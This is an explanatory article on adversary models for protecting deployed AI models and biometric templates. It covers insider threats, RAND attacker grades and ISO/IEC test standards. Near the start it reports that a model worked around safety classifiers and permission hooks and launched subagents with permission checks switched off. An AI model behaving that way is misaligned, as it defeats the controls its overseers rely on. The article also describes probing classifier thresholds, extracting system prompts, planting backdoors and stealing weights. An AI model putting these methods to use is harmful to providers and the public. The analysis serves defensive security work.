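# Adversary models for insider and outsider threats to AI model access systems

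## What is a model access system, and what does an adversary model say about it?

A model access system controls who may use a deployed AI model and which of its capabilities they can use. It includes customer accounts, keys, the safeguards that block some requests, and the internal tools a company's own staff use to reach the model. These systems matter more now that companies sell one model at several levels of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that have identical model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, but different access systems. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, and its safeguards block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it.

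A model access system relies on model secrets, meaning information whose disclosure would weaken a model's protection. Examples include weights, access keys, classifier settings, hidden instructions and unpublished training methods. Weights are the worst to lose, because anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the access system.

An outsider is an adversary who starts with no more access than the public or an ordinary customer. An insider is a person or system whose authorised access can lead to harm, knowingly or not. The definition must include systems because AI models now work inside AI companies with their own permissions. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, and very rarely starting subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. These cases were fewer than 0.01% of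 monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own.

### One request, from login to answer

Take a fictional company, Wrenfield, that sells access to a single large language model. Ordinary customers can ask about most things, but not for detailed help with dangerous viruses. Vetted laboratories can ask about viruses too. Logins aside, Wrenfield has four secrets:

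- the weights of its model;
- a capability key, a random string that Wrenfield's servers attach to requests from vetted laboratories and that unlocks detailed virology;
- a classifier threshold, the score at which an automated filter blocks an exchange;
- hidden instructions, a page of text that the servers place in front of every conversation and do not show to customers.

Suppose a virologist at a vetted laboratory sends a question. The login is the first step that can refuse her. Her software presents an access key that Wrenfield issued to the laboratory, and a server checks it. The check shows only that the sender has the key, so its reliability depends on how well the laboratory guards the key.

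A second server then looks up what the account may do, which is its capability permission. At Wrenfield this permission relies on the capability key, which the server attaches to the virologist's request and to no one else's. Real companies also grant permission by subject. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned a biology programme that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected researchers and leave the cybersecurity ones in place. Companies can also reduce an account's permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, under which its model GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

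The system adds the hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, to the request at this point. They cannot block a request themselves, but they change what the model will refuse. Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests.

The next components are classifiers, separate AI systems that score text for signs of misuse. An input classifier scores the question, and an output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair at Anthropic with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the question, because an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own. They then split the work into two stages to save computing power. A classifier that needs little computing power screens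 every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that decides. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the main model already produces as it writes. That system flagged 0.05% of exchanges on real traffic.

The secrets in this layer are the classifier and its threshold. A low threshold blocks more honest customers, and a high one lets more attacks through. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one second-stage classifier so that the classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Knowing that target would be of little use to an attacker, but someone who had both the threshold and a copy of the classifier could privately revise a request until its score fell below the threshold.

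An outsider can also estimate a classifier's threshold by trial and error. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. A customer could keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and so learn roughly where the threshold is without knowing its value. This is one reason to look for patterns across many requests, which is part of why Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days.

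The last component that can refuse a request is the model itself, through its training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which is why OpenAI surrounds it with system-level classifiers and later offline detection. The refusal training is stored only in the model's weights, so anyone who can alter the weights can train the refusals away.

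### The route that staff use

Wrenfield staff log in to internal tools, and from there they can reach test versions of the model, the safeguard settings, and the storage that holds the weights. An engineer who repairs a server, for example, does not send a question through the classifier.

Some of those test versions have no safeguards, such as the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic says exists during training. Anthropic lets external evaluators test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Testers need unrestricted versions because a refusal reveals little about what a model could do for a criminal. As a result, some employees and contractors routinely use something that no customer can buy. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a malicious insider who passes the weights to a foreign government,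 or who removes the filters and uses the model for a large cyberattack. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither would require the insider to defeat the customer-facing checks.

Companies put controls on this route. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The monitoring and evaluation target the model's behaviour. Isolation and encryption also limit what a person can take, though encryption protects a stored copy only until a server has to run it.

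That limit applies to every model secret to some degree, because a service cannot run unless some person or system holds its secrets. The table lists the minimum set of holders for each secret, based on how a hosted model works and not on a published standard.

| Model secret | Who or what must hold it for the service to run |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Every server that runs the model, in usable form. No person needs to read them, but people who administer those servers or retrain the model can often reach them. |
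| Customer's access key | The customer. The company needs only a one-way fingerprint of the key in order to check it. |
| Capability key | The server that attaches it to approved requests and whatever component checks it. The vetted customer never needs to see it. |
| Classifier threshold | The server that runs the classifier. The team that tunes it will know it too. |
| Hidden instructions | The model, as readable text, in every conversation. Their writers will know them too. |
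| Unpublished training methods | Nobody. Researchers need them only to build the next model. |

Hidden instructions are the hardest of these to keep secret, because the model that must read them also responds to outside users. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, cites research in which a few fixed queries, such as a request to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for certain models and datasets. The company could remove its training methods from every server that customers can reach, but its researchers would still remember them.

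### What an adversary model states

Nobody can judge whether Wrenfield's protection is good enough until someone says who the attacker is. An adversary model is a stated assumption about an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, which people use to judge a system. Researchers divide these parts slightly differently. Vassilev and colleagues use goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues use the same three and argue for adding cost, reasoning that people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

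**Goal.** Three harms need separate treatment: theft of the model, misuse of it in place, and tampering with it.

An attacker can steal a copy of a model by taking its weights or by training another model on a large number of its answers. The second method, called distillation, produces an imitation, and Anthropic says people have tried it on Claude at large scale. An attacker who takes the weights has the model itself, and changing passwords at Wrenfield won't stop them from using it.

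In misuse in place, the attacker uses the model for something Wrenfield forbids while the model stays on Wrenfield's own servers. If Wrenfield notices, it can end the misuse by cutting off access. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* relays a Bloomberg report of such a case from April 2026. A group was regularly using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected companies. The group drew on the expertise of a person who had permission to evaluate Anthropic's models for a third-party company, and it used details from a data breach at another firm to guess the model's online location. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond a vendor's environment, and the report does not mention stolen weights.

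Tampering changes the model or its safeguards so that they fail later or for other people. A Wrenfield employee might raise the classifier threshold for a friend's account. Another might plant a backdoor, a word that makes the model drop its restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived later safety training. Tampering may require only permission to make changes, without access to any secret.

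The NIST taxonomy covers some of these threats. It lists four attacker goals, which are to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy and enable misuse, and it places model theft under privacy. But Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their taxonomy therefore covers extracting details of a model through queries but not an engineer copying the weights to a drive, which is a large gap for a study of insiders.

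**Access and resources.** Access is what the attacker can query, read or change. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish query access, control of training data, control of documents that the model will read, and control of the model's parameters. Resources are people, money, time and skill, and RAND, a US research institute, ranks attackers largely by these. A complete adversary model for Wrenfield might specify two people with an ordinary account, no inside knowledge and three months to work, who want detailed virology information. If the same pair had a safeguard engineer's login, keeping the threshold secret would no longer matter, because they could change it.

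**Knowledge.** Researchers usually classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and works through its normal interface. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the weights if it is a generative model. Vassilev and colleagues extend the term to cover knowledge of the defences. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

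An adversary's knowledge of a system doesn't always match their access to it. Suppose a former Wrenfield engineer remembers the threshold and the hidden instructions, but their login no longer works. They have much of an insider's knowledge with only an outsider's access.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and concluded that researchers often assume attackers know more than is realistic. Attackers could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not access it at all. Because the survey mainly concerns third-party access, it supports a black-box assumption for outsiders but provides little evidence about staff. Even outsiders can sometimes learn more than a black-box assumption allows. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used only queries to work out previously unknown internal dimensions of commercial language models.

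Cryptographers settled the question differently, by choosing the assumption that is safest for the designer. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. For example, an enemy might capture one of the identical cipher devices that an army has issued to its units. The army must design and distribute new devices if the safety of its messages depended on keeping the mechanism secret, but it only has to change the key if their safety depended on a short key that operators change each day.

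The capability key is the only one of Wrenfield's secrets that behaves like that daily key. It is short and random, so an attacker who has seen the old one knows nothing about the new one. Wrenfield can change its threshold or its hidden instructions just as fast, but the new version will probably resemble the old one, so most of what the attacker learned will still apply. The weights fit the principle worst because they are both secret and very expensive to replace.

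Wrenfield also cannot prove that its classifier would withstand someone who knew everything about it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, so confidence in a defence has to come from testing. Testers need to be told something about the system before they start, but "grey-box" is too loose an instruction because it covers both a person who has read the hidden instructions and a person who holds the weights but not the training data. The standards for stored fingerprints and faces divide an attacker's knowledge more finely.

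## How do the biometric standards grade an adversary?

Biometric systems recognise people by a physical or behavioural trait, such as a fingerprint, face, iris or voice. Most store a template, a list of numbers that software extracts from a scan of the trait. A stolen template does more lasting harm than a stolen password. According to ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Biometric information protection* (2022), people usually can't change the credential after a theft, because they can't change their bodies. At most they can enrol another finger or the other eye.

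*ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes* (Gomez-Barrero, 2025) describes how researchers rebuilt hand, face and iris samples from unprotected templates, disproving engineers' once common belief that a template revealed nothing about the body it came from. Their method, hill-climbing, starts from a guess, makes small changes, and keeps those that raise the match score. *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel, 2021) reports that attackers can also turn the numbers a neural network uses to represent a face back into an approximate picture of it, and can infer gender, race and age from them. A thief could use the rebuilt face to impersonate its owner, or compare templates from two databases to link the owner's accounts.

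Biometric template protection methods store data derived from a biometric trait, so that someone who steals the record does not learn the trait.

### How a protected record works

A well-run website stores a cryptographic hash of each password, the output of a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. This doesn't work directly for faces, because two photographs of the same face never produce exactly the same numbers, and changing a single bit produces a completely different hash.

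The biometric standards split the record into a pseudonymous identifier and auxiliary data, which the operator can store separately. At enrolment, an encoder produces both from the person's features and some random data. At login, the system combines a new scan with the auxiliary data to produce a second identifier, then measures how similar it is to the first.

One scheme of this kind is fuzzy commitment, which Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel describe. Here is a miniature version with six-bit templates:

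1. At enrolment, the scan gives 101100. The system picks a random codeword made of two bits, each written three times, such as 111000. It stores a string that marks where the two differ, 010100, as the auxiliary data. It stores a hash of 111000 as the pseudonymous identifier.
2. At login, the new scan gives 101110, which is one bit off. The system flips the bits that the auxiliary data mark and gets 111010.
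3. The system corrects the error by majority vote within each group of three, which gives 111000. The hash of this codeword matches the stored one, so the system accepts the person.

The record contains neither the scan nor the codeword. But this version has only four possible codewords, so a thief could hash all four, find the match, and combine it with the auxiliary data to recover the scan. A real scheme needs too many codewords for anyone to try them all.

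### What a protected record must withstand

ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements that bear on theft:

- Irreversibility: nobody can use the record to learn anything about the original biometric data.
- Unlinkability: nobody can link two records to each other, or to the person they came from.
- Renewability: the system can create many unlinkable records from one person, each of which still recognises that person without revealing the original.

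Cancelling the old record is a separate property in the standard, revocability, and an operator needs both properties to recover from a theft.

The miniature scheme can issue new records, but it fails the unlinkability requirement. If the same person enrols again with the same scan and the codeword 000111, the new auxiliary data are 101011. A thief who compares the auxiliary data in both records finds that they differ in every position, which gives 111111. That string is a valid codeword, and only 4 of the 64 six-bit strings are, so the records probably belong to one person. Longer strings would make the inference much stronger. *BioDeepHash* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists this "decodability attack" among the weaknesses of schemes that rely on error-correcting codes.

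To measure unlinkability with the method Gomez-Barrero presents, testers enrol the same people in about ten simulated applications, each with different keys. They then compare records across the applications and check whether pairs from one person score differently from pairs from two people. The result runs from 0, where the scores don't help a thief link records, to 1, where they always reveal that two records belong to the same person. In one experiment she cites, badly chosen keys raised the result from 0.02 to 0.45. A low result applies only to the comparison method the testers tried, and a thief might find a better one.

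ISO/IEC 30136, *Information technology — Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (2018), is the companion standard on testing. It distinguishes a secrecy compromise, in which an adversary gets the system to recognise them as an enrolled person, from a privacy compromise, in which an adversary discovers part of that person's original biometric data. Either can happen without the other. A stranger whose face resembles a customer's closely enough could get into the account without learning anything about the customer's face. A thief who recovers a tenth of an iris template has breached the owner's privacy but probably can't log in with it.

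### The five adversary models

ISO/IEC 30136 defines five adversary models for its tests. The table follows Gomez-Barrero, who edits the revision of the standard.

| Model | Knowledge of the design | Data and access | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | None | Protected records; the system as a black box; no large biometric databases | Unknown |
| Collision | Not specified | Large biometric databases; a system that generates identifiers similar to the target's | Unknown |
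| Standard | Full | Protected records; statistical properties of the enrolled data | Safe |
| Advanced | Full | As in the standard model, plus the ability to choose what the system processes | Safe |
| Full disclosure | Full | Protected records; statistical properties of the enrolled data | Compromised |

Suppose a gym opens its door by face recognition, and a thief has copied its records. In the naive model, the thief doesn't know how the records work but can hold faces or photographs up to the camera and see whether the door opens.

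In the collision model, the thief can work at home. They might have 100,000 photographs of strangers and a similar face recognition product, and run the photographs through it until one produces an identifier that matches a stolen record. If the product confuses two people once in 10,000 comparisons, about ten of the photographs should match any given member. The gym can't detect this by counting failed attempts, because none of them happen at the gym. A scheme's resistance to this adversary therefore depends heavily on how rarely the recognition system confuses two people.

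*An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack with similar tools on systems that try to remove traits such as gender from face data while keeping the data useful for recognition. The attackers used the protection algorithm as a black box, ran a fairly small set of labelled faces through it, and looked at which results most resembled an intercepted record. They identified gender correctly up to about 90% of the time. These systems were not template protection schemes, but the same approach could threaten any scheme that gives similar people similar records.

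The standard, advanced and full-disclosure models are the "general" models. All three assume that the adversary knows the design, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. They also assume that the adversary knows statistical properties of the enrolled data, such as which feature values are common.

In the standard model, the secret key is safe. For example, a gym might keep a key on each member's card, so that stolen records are of little use without the cards.

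The advanced model adds what cryptographers call chosen-plaintext and chosen-ciphertext attacks. The adversary can learn from the secret key's effects without seeing it, either by having the system process a face of their choice with the key or by submitting altered protected data and observing the result.

In the full-disclosure model, the adversary also has the key, which is a harsher test than Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The only remaining protection comes from the information the scheme destroyed when it created the record and from any one-way functions it used.

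The five models do not form a single ranking from weakest to strongest adversary. An adversary with the key can do at least as much analysis as one without it, so full disclosure is stricter than the standard model. But the general models do not explicitly give the adversary a large database of faces. A scheme could show no mathematical weakness under the standard model and still be broken by a thief who tries enough photographs. None of the models specifies the adversary's money, staff or time.

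ISO/IEC 30136 also includes an optional measure, the successful attack rate, which is the probability that an "informed adversary" gets a false acceptance. An informed adversary has compromised some of the enrolment records, and any secret parameters, of one or more systems that share enrolled people, possibly including the target system. If the gym's members also use face recognition at a bank, the measure could express how likely a thief with the gym's records and keys is to get into a member's bank account. The ordinary false match rate doesn't reflect this risk, because it measures how often the system confuses one person with another when no stolen data is used. The successful attack rate covers only secrecy compromise, so a scheme could do well on it and still leak pictures of its users' faces.

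The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 30136 is due for replacement. BioML, Gomez-Barrero's research group, expects the revision to add the unlinkability test (*The revision of ISO/IEC 30136 has started!*, 2024). DIN, the German standards body, opened a first draft for public comment until 11 May 2026 (*Information technology*, 2026). It then opened a second consultation, until 20 August 2026, on a draft with "Evaluation and testing" in its title instead of "Performance testing". In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the 2018 edition as the published standard and the draft as the next version.

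### Two schemes under full disclosure

Two schemes can look equally safe while their keys are secret and then fare very differently once an adversary has the keys.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so a server can compare an encrypted face template with an encrypted new scan without decrypting either. In theory the comparison is as accurate as it would be without encryption, which is a major advantage over schemes that discard information. But encryption is reversible by design. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel call this the method's greatest disadvantage, because an adversary who obtains the decryption key can recover the original templates completely. The probability of reconstruction under full disclosure is therefore 1.

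A Bloom-filter scheme discards information instead. It divides the template into blocks, reads each column of bits in a block as a number, and stores only which numbers occurred, not their order or how often each one appeared. If a block's four columns read 3, 7, 3 and 5, the scheme stores the set {3, 5, 7}. There are 36 sequences of four numbers that use exactly those three values, so a thief who knows the key and the design has a 1 in 36 chance of guessing the right one, provided that all 36 are equally likely. The chances multiply across blocks. For one such scheme under full disclosure, Gomez-Barrero gives a reconstruction probability of 2^-40,960.

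That number is too small for guessing ever to succeed, but it is correct only if biometric data are uniform. Gomez-Barrero warns in the same presentation that analysts can't treat them as uniform, because neighbouring bits are correlated and some templates also have symmetries. Neighbouring columns of an iris template, for instance, tend to be similar. If the thief in the example assumes that the two matching numbers are adjacent, as in 3, 3, 7, 5, only 18 of the 36 sequences remain. Halving the possibilities in each of 64 blocks would make the full template 2^64 times easier to guess. Real correlations could reduce the count by more or less than this, and Gomez-Barrero notes that nobody has yet proposed a general method for modelling them.

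The count also applies only to finding the exact original template. A thief who wants to log in needs only a template close enough for the system to accept, which may be much easier to find. Gomez-Barrero therefore includes a second check, which compares reconstructed templates with the originals. The scheme passes if they differ by more than templates from two different people usually do.

Irreversibility is also only one of the three requirements. Song and colleagues cite two studies that found Bloom-filter schemes linkable, and a later attack that exploited similarities between protected records. The 2016 paper behind the 2^-40,960 figure came after both linkability studies and presented its scheme as unlinkable. The studies therefore don't directly refute that scheme, but they are a reason to distrust a single extreme number as a summary of security.

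The ranking of these two schemes depends on the adversary model. If the key is safe, well-implemented homomorphic encryption may be the better choice, since it preserves accuracy and its records reveal almost nothing. But it offers no protection if the key is compromised, while the Bloom filter may still offer some.

### What researchers leave out of "full disclosure"

Researchers who claim a scheme survives full disclosure still have to decide exactly what the adversary gets. Two papers from one research group show how much that decision can matter.

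BioDeepHash, the 2024 scheme, trains a neural network to give every image of one person's face or iris the same code, 96 to 144 bits long. The system mixes this code with a random string, hashes the result, and stores the hash and the string. The operator cancels a record by changing the string. Song and colleagues describe their adversary as the full-disclosure one, who knows the algorithms, the secrets and the model. This adversary has the matching rule, the random strings, the stored hashes, and the network's structure and weights. It does not have the enrolled people's codes or the network's confidence scores for them, because the system deletes both after enrolment.

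This exclusion is mostly reasonable. The scheme is meant to hide the code, and a thief who copies a database can't take the code because it is no longer stored there. However, the system recomputes the code each time the person logs in, and someone who could watch the server's memory could copy it then. The claim therefore holds for stolen records but not for a compromised server.

The paper's figures also assume that all codes are equally likely. For a database of 804 irises and 96-bit codes, Song and colleagues calculate that an adversary would need about 10^22 guesses for a 0.01% chance of finding any enrolled code. But an adversary who has the network could feed it real iris images and collect the codes it tends to produce. Song and colleagues tested this with 800 images of unenrolled irises from each of two datasets, and the system accepted none of them. That is encouraging, but zero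 acceptances in 800 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, a collision adversary with 10,000 images would get about 40 acceptances.

The second paper, *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), leaves out something more important. It proposes a scheme called MPLCE, which uses several neural networks trained to recognise the same enrolled people. Each network numbers those people in its own shuffled order, so person 17 for one network might be person 140 for another. At login, the system joins the numbers from all the networks into one string, mixes it with a random string that is not secret, and hashes the result.

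The shuffling provides nearly all of the scheme's measured strength. With 200 enrolled people and 16 networks, an adversary who doesn't know the numbering has to consider

200^16 ≈ 2^122.3 possible strings.

Without the shuffling, all 16 networks would give a person the same number, so there would be only 200 possible strings, or about 2^7.6. The paper reports both figures.

Song and colleagues again adopt the full-disclosure model. Their adversary has the stored records, the random strings, and the structure and weights of every network. It does not have the original images, the networks' internal features, the joined strings, the inputs to the hash, or the tables that record how each network's numbering was shuffled. They argue that the tables can be withheld because they are not part of the stored records and do not derive from biometric data.

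Those are reasons a database thief might not find the tables, but the tables are still secret, and the operator generates them once and keeps relying on them, much like a secret key. If full disclosure means that the secret key is compromised, the adversary should have the tables too. An adversary with the tables would need to hash only 200 strings to find the one behind any record, which a laptop could do in well under a second. The analysis of MPLCE therefore fits the standard model better than full disclosure.

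The paper's guessing experiment is inconclusive. The researchers made a billion random guesses in each setting without finding a match, but they drew the guesses from the full set of possibilities, which assumes that the tables are secret. An adversary might also be able to rebuild the tables from the networks. If every network has learned the same 200 faces, several of them will often classify a stranger's photograph as the same person, so numbers that repeatedly appear together probably refer to one individual. The researchers did not test this.

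Finding the right string would still not give the adversary a picture of anyone's face. To get one, they would have to attack the networks themselves. Song and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks and analyze only the protection of stored records.

Strong claims in this field often rest on weak evidence. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel surveyed protection methods for neural-network face recognition and found that most evaluations of irreversibility, renewability and unlinkability relied on theoretical assumptions or assertion, with little practical testing. ISO/IEC 30136 accepts both proofs and experiments. A proof can cover every adversary with limited computing power, but only if its assumptions hold, while an experiment covers just the attack tested.

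### Adversaries inside the system

The papers on BioDeepHash and MPLCE mainly address a thief who copies a database and leaves. *Analysis of Biometric Authentication Protocols in the Blackbox Model* (Simoens, Bringer and colleagues, 2011) studies adversaries who are part of the running system. It divides a biometric system into a sensor that captures the scan, an authentication server that decides whether to grant access, a database that stores the references, and a matcher that compares the scan with a reference. Designers separate these roles so that no single component controls all the information.

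In this analysis, an internal adversary is a corrupted component. An honest-but-curious component follows the rules but records everything that passes through it. A malicious component can also alter messages and send extra ones. Simoens and colleagues assumed that a protocol already withstood outsiders and honest-but-curious insiders, and then asked what a malicious authentication server, database or matcher could do. They also let the adversary control the sensor or pose as a user, but only if it also controlled one of those three components.

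One scheme grades the result of an attack by how much the adversary learns about a stored reference. Minimum leakage is enough to link two references to one person. Authorisation leakage is enough to construct a scan that the system would accept. Full leakage reveals the whole reference. In ISO/IEC terms, these levels correspond roughly to a failure of unlinkability, the means for a secrecy compromise, and a complete privacy compromise.

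Simoens and colleagues report successful attacks on several published protocols, including ones from 2007, 2008 and 2010. They trace the problem to conflicting design goals. The biometric data must stay hidden from the components, yet the matcher must output the distance between two hidden templates. Some component must therefore be able to combine or change encrypted data without decrypting them. The 2007 protocol does this with a form of encryption in which multiplying two encrypted bits produces an encryption of their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

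A malicious server can exploit such a property by flipping one hidden bit of the new scan and asking the matcher for the distance again. If the distance falls by one, the original bit differed from the stored reference. If it rises by one, they matched. By repeating this for every bit, a server that knows the scan can work out the whole reference. Limiting the matcher to a yes-or-no answer would slow the server down, but it could still learn from changes that turn a yes into a no.

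This server never obtains the decryption key, but its job alone gives it the powers of the advanced model, because it can choose what the system processes and see the result. If we considered only who holds the key, we would class the server as a standard adversary and miss the attack. Simoens and colleagues observed in 2011 that treating the authentication server as a possible adversary was rather new, and that the designers of many protocols had not planned for it.

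## Who counts as an insider, and how capable is one?

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, grades attackers mainly by the money, staff and time that the biometric standards leave out. It defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access |
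| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3, insiders | Not specified; much less expertise than a syndicate | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate | Significant access to sensitive resources |
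| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

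These figures are rough ceilings, so a defender would treat three hackers with $40,000 as OC3. The grades describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence agency could run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

RAND pairs each grade with a security level, SL1 to SL5:

| Level | What it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
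| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
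| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations (OC5) | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND first includes insiders at SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2024, it judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

Both scales cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND deliberately excludes tampering with a model and misuse of legitimate access, so a company could reach SL3 and still be vulnerable to both.

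The scales also rest on expert judgement, not measured attack rates. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. With their help, it scored how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each grade of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5. The experts disagreed more about the top two grades than about OC1 to OC3, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

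### Why insiders share a grade with crime syndicates

RAND's OC3 category includes both a team of ten professional hackers with $1 million and a single researcher with staff access. RAND groups them because robust protection against either costs about the same. It notes that the measures needed overlap only partly, so its SL3 benchmark includes everything needed for both.

Suppose Wrenfield, the fictional company that sells access to a language model, cuts the number of people who can reach the model's weights from 200 to 20, and makes those 20 work through software that runs the model but doesn't export the weights. These steps obstruct a disgruntled researcher. They also obstruct a syndicate that has taken over the researcher's laptop, because the syndicate gains only the researcher's permissions.

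Other measures help against only one of the two. Fast software updates keep hackers from using known flaws to get in, but they don't stop the researcher, who already has access. A programme that looks for warning signs among staff can't detect a gang on another continent. If Wrenfield hired expert hackers to attack it from outside and they failed, it would have tested only part of what SL3 requires.

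Insiders share the OC3 grade with syndicates, but they don't fit RAND's rule that each grade includes all the capacities of the grades below it. A researcher who can reach the weights may be a worse hacker than an OC1 hobbyist. RAND also bases each feasibility score on whichever member of the grade is best at that attack. The OC3 scores therefore describe a composite attacker with a syndicate's hacking skills and an insider's access. They are a cautious basis for design, but they don't show what a real insider could do alone.

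### A researcher, a recruit and an executive

An insider's capability depends on which secrets their job lets them reach. A Wrenfield researcher who has lost a promotion might want to take the weights to a competitor. She can run and retrain the model, and she knows which alerts the security team tends to ignore, but she has no budget or accomplices. RAND names disgruntled employees as an example of OC3, and she fits that description well. A Wrenfield salesperson with the same grievance has a login, but it doesn't get him anywhere near the weights, so he is closer to an OC2 attacker with a small head start.

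Now suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits the researcher. It can tell her which files matter, give her tools that exploit software flaws the vendors don't know about, and pay her through channels that Wrenfield can't see. Together they have both access and expertise, where each had only one before. RAND grades operations, and a state now runs this one, so it is OC4, or OC5 if Wrenfield is one of that state's few top priorities. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, likewise consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside group, such as an intelligence agency or organised criminals, recruits and directs them.

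Her grade as an attacker has risen by at least one level, but her login is the same, so Wrenfield can't tell her grade from its own records. Wrenfield has to decide in advance whether to defend against recruited staff, and if it chooses to, SL3 is not enough. RAND's SL4 adds a more advanced insider-threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

RAND's definition of OC3 describes crime syndicates without prior access and insiders without a syndicate's resources. A syndicate that recruited an insider would have both access and resources, so it would be stronger than either and fit neither description. RAND has no separate grade for such an attacker.

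The executive is harder to classify. Suppose Wrenfield's chief operating officer wants a copy of the weights for a private venture. He doesn't have a login to the servers and wouldn't know how to use one. But he can ask the infrastructure team to prepare a copy "for a partner", approve the exception himself, and tell the security team to close the alert. SL3 requires several people to authorise sensitive access, but this works only if the others feel able to refuse him.

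RAND adds two relevant protections at SL4: a security team with the power to resist pressure to compromise, and vetting of investors and others in positions of influence. Judged by the defences needed against him, the executive is closer to OC4 than to OC3, though he may have less money and technical skill than either grade suggests. Unlike the researcher, he needs other people to carry out his instructions, and any of them might report him.

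### One login, four explanations

Suppose Wrenfield's logs show that an engineer's account copied a saved version of the model to an unapproved server at 2 a.m. At least four explanations would fit this record.

The engineer may be malicious. He may want money or revenge, or he may have taken the job to spy, which RAND calls candidate placement. Background checks and the threat of prosecution can deter or catch some malicious engineers.

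An insider may be acting under coercion. RAND lists extortion as a separate way of obtaining model weights. Checks at hiring do little to prevent this, because the insider may have been honest when he joined. Fear of punishment can help a blackmailer, since an engineer who has already broken one rule has a reason to hide it. Wrenfield is more likely to find out about coercion if its staff can report threats without losing their jobs.

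An insider may also be careless, such as an engineer who sends model weights to the wrong place while repairing a fault. A background check would find no motive. Software that refuses to send weights to unapproved servers would stop this engineer, as well as a malicious or coerced one who took the same route.

Finally, someone else may have used the engineer's account while he was asleep. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight cleaners at a London bank and installed devices that recorded what staff typed. Carelessness can also let an attacker impersonate an employee. The breach at LastPass, a password storage company, began when attackers exploited a flaw on an employee's own computer that had had a fix available for more than two years.

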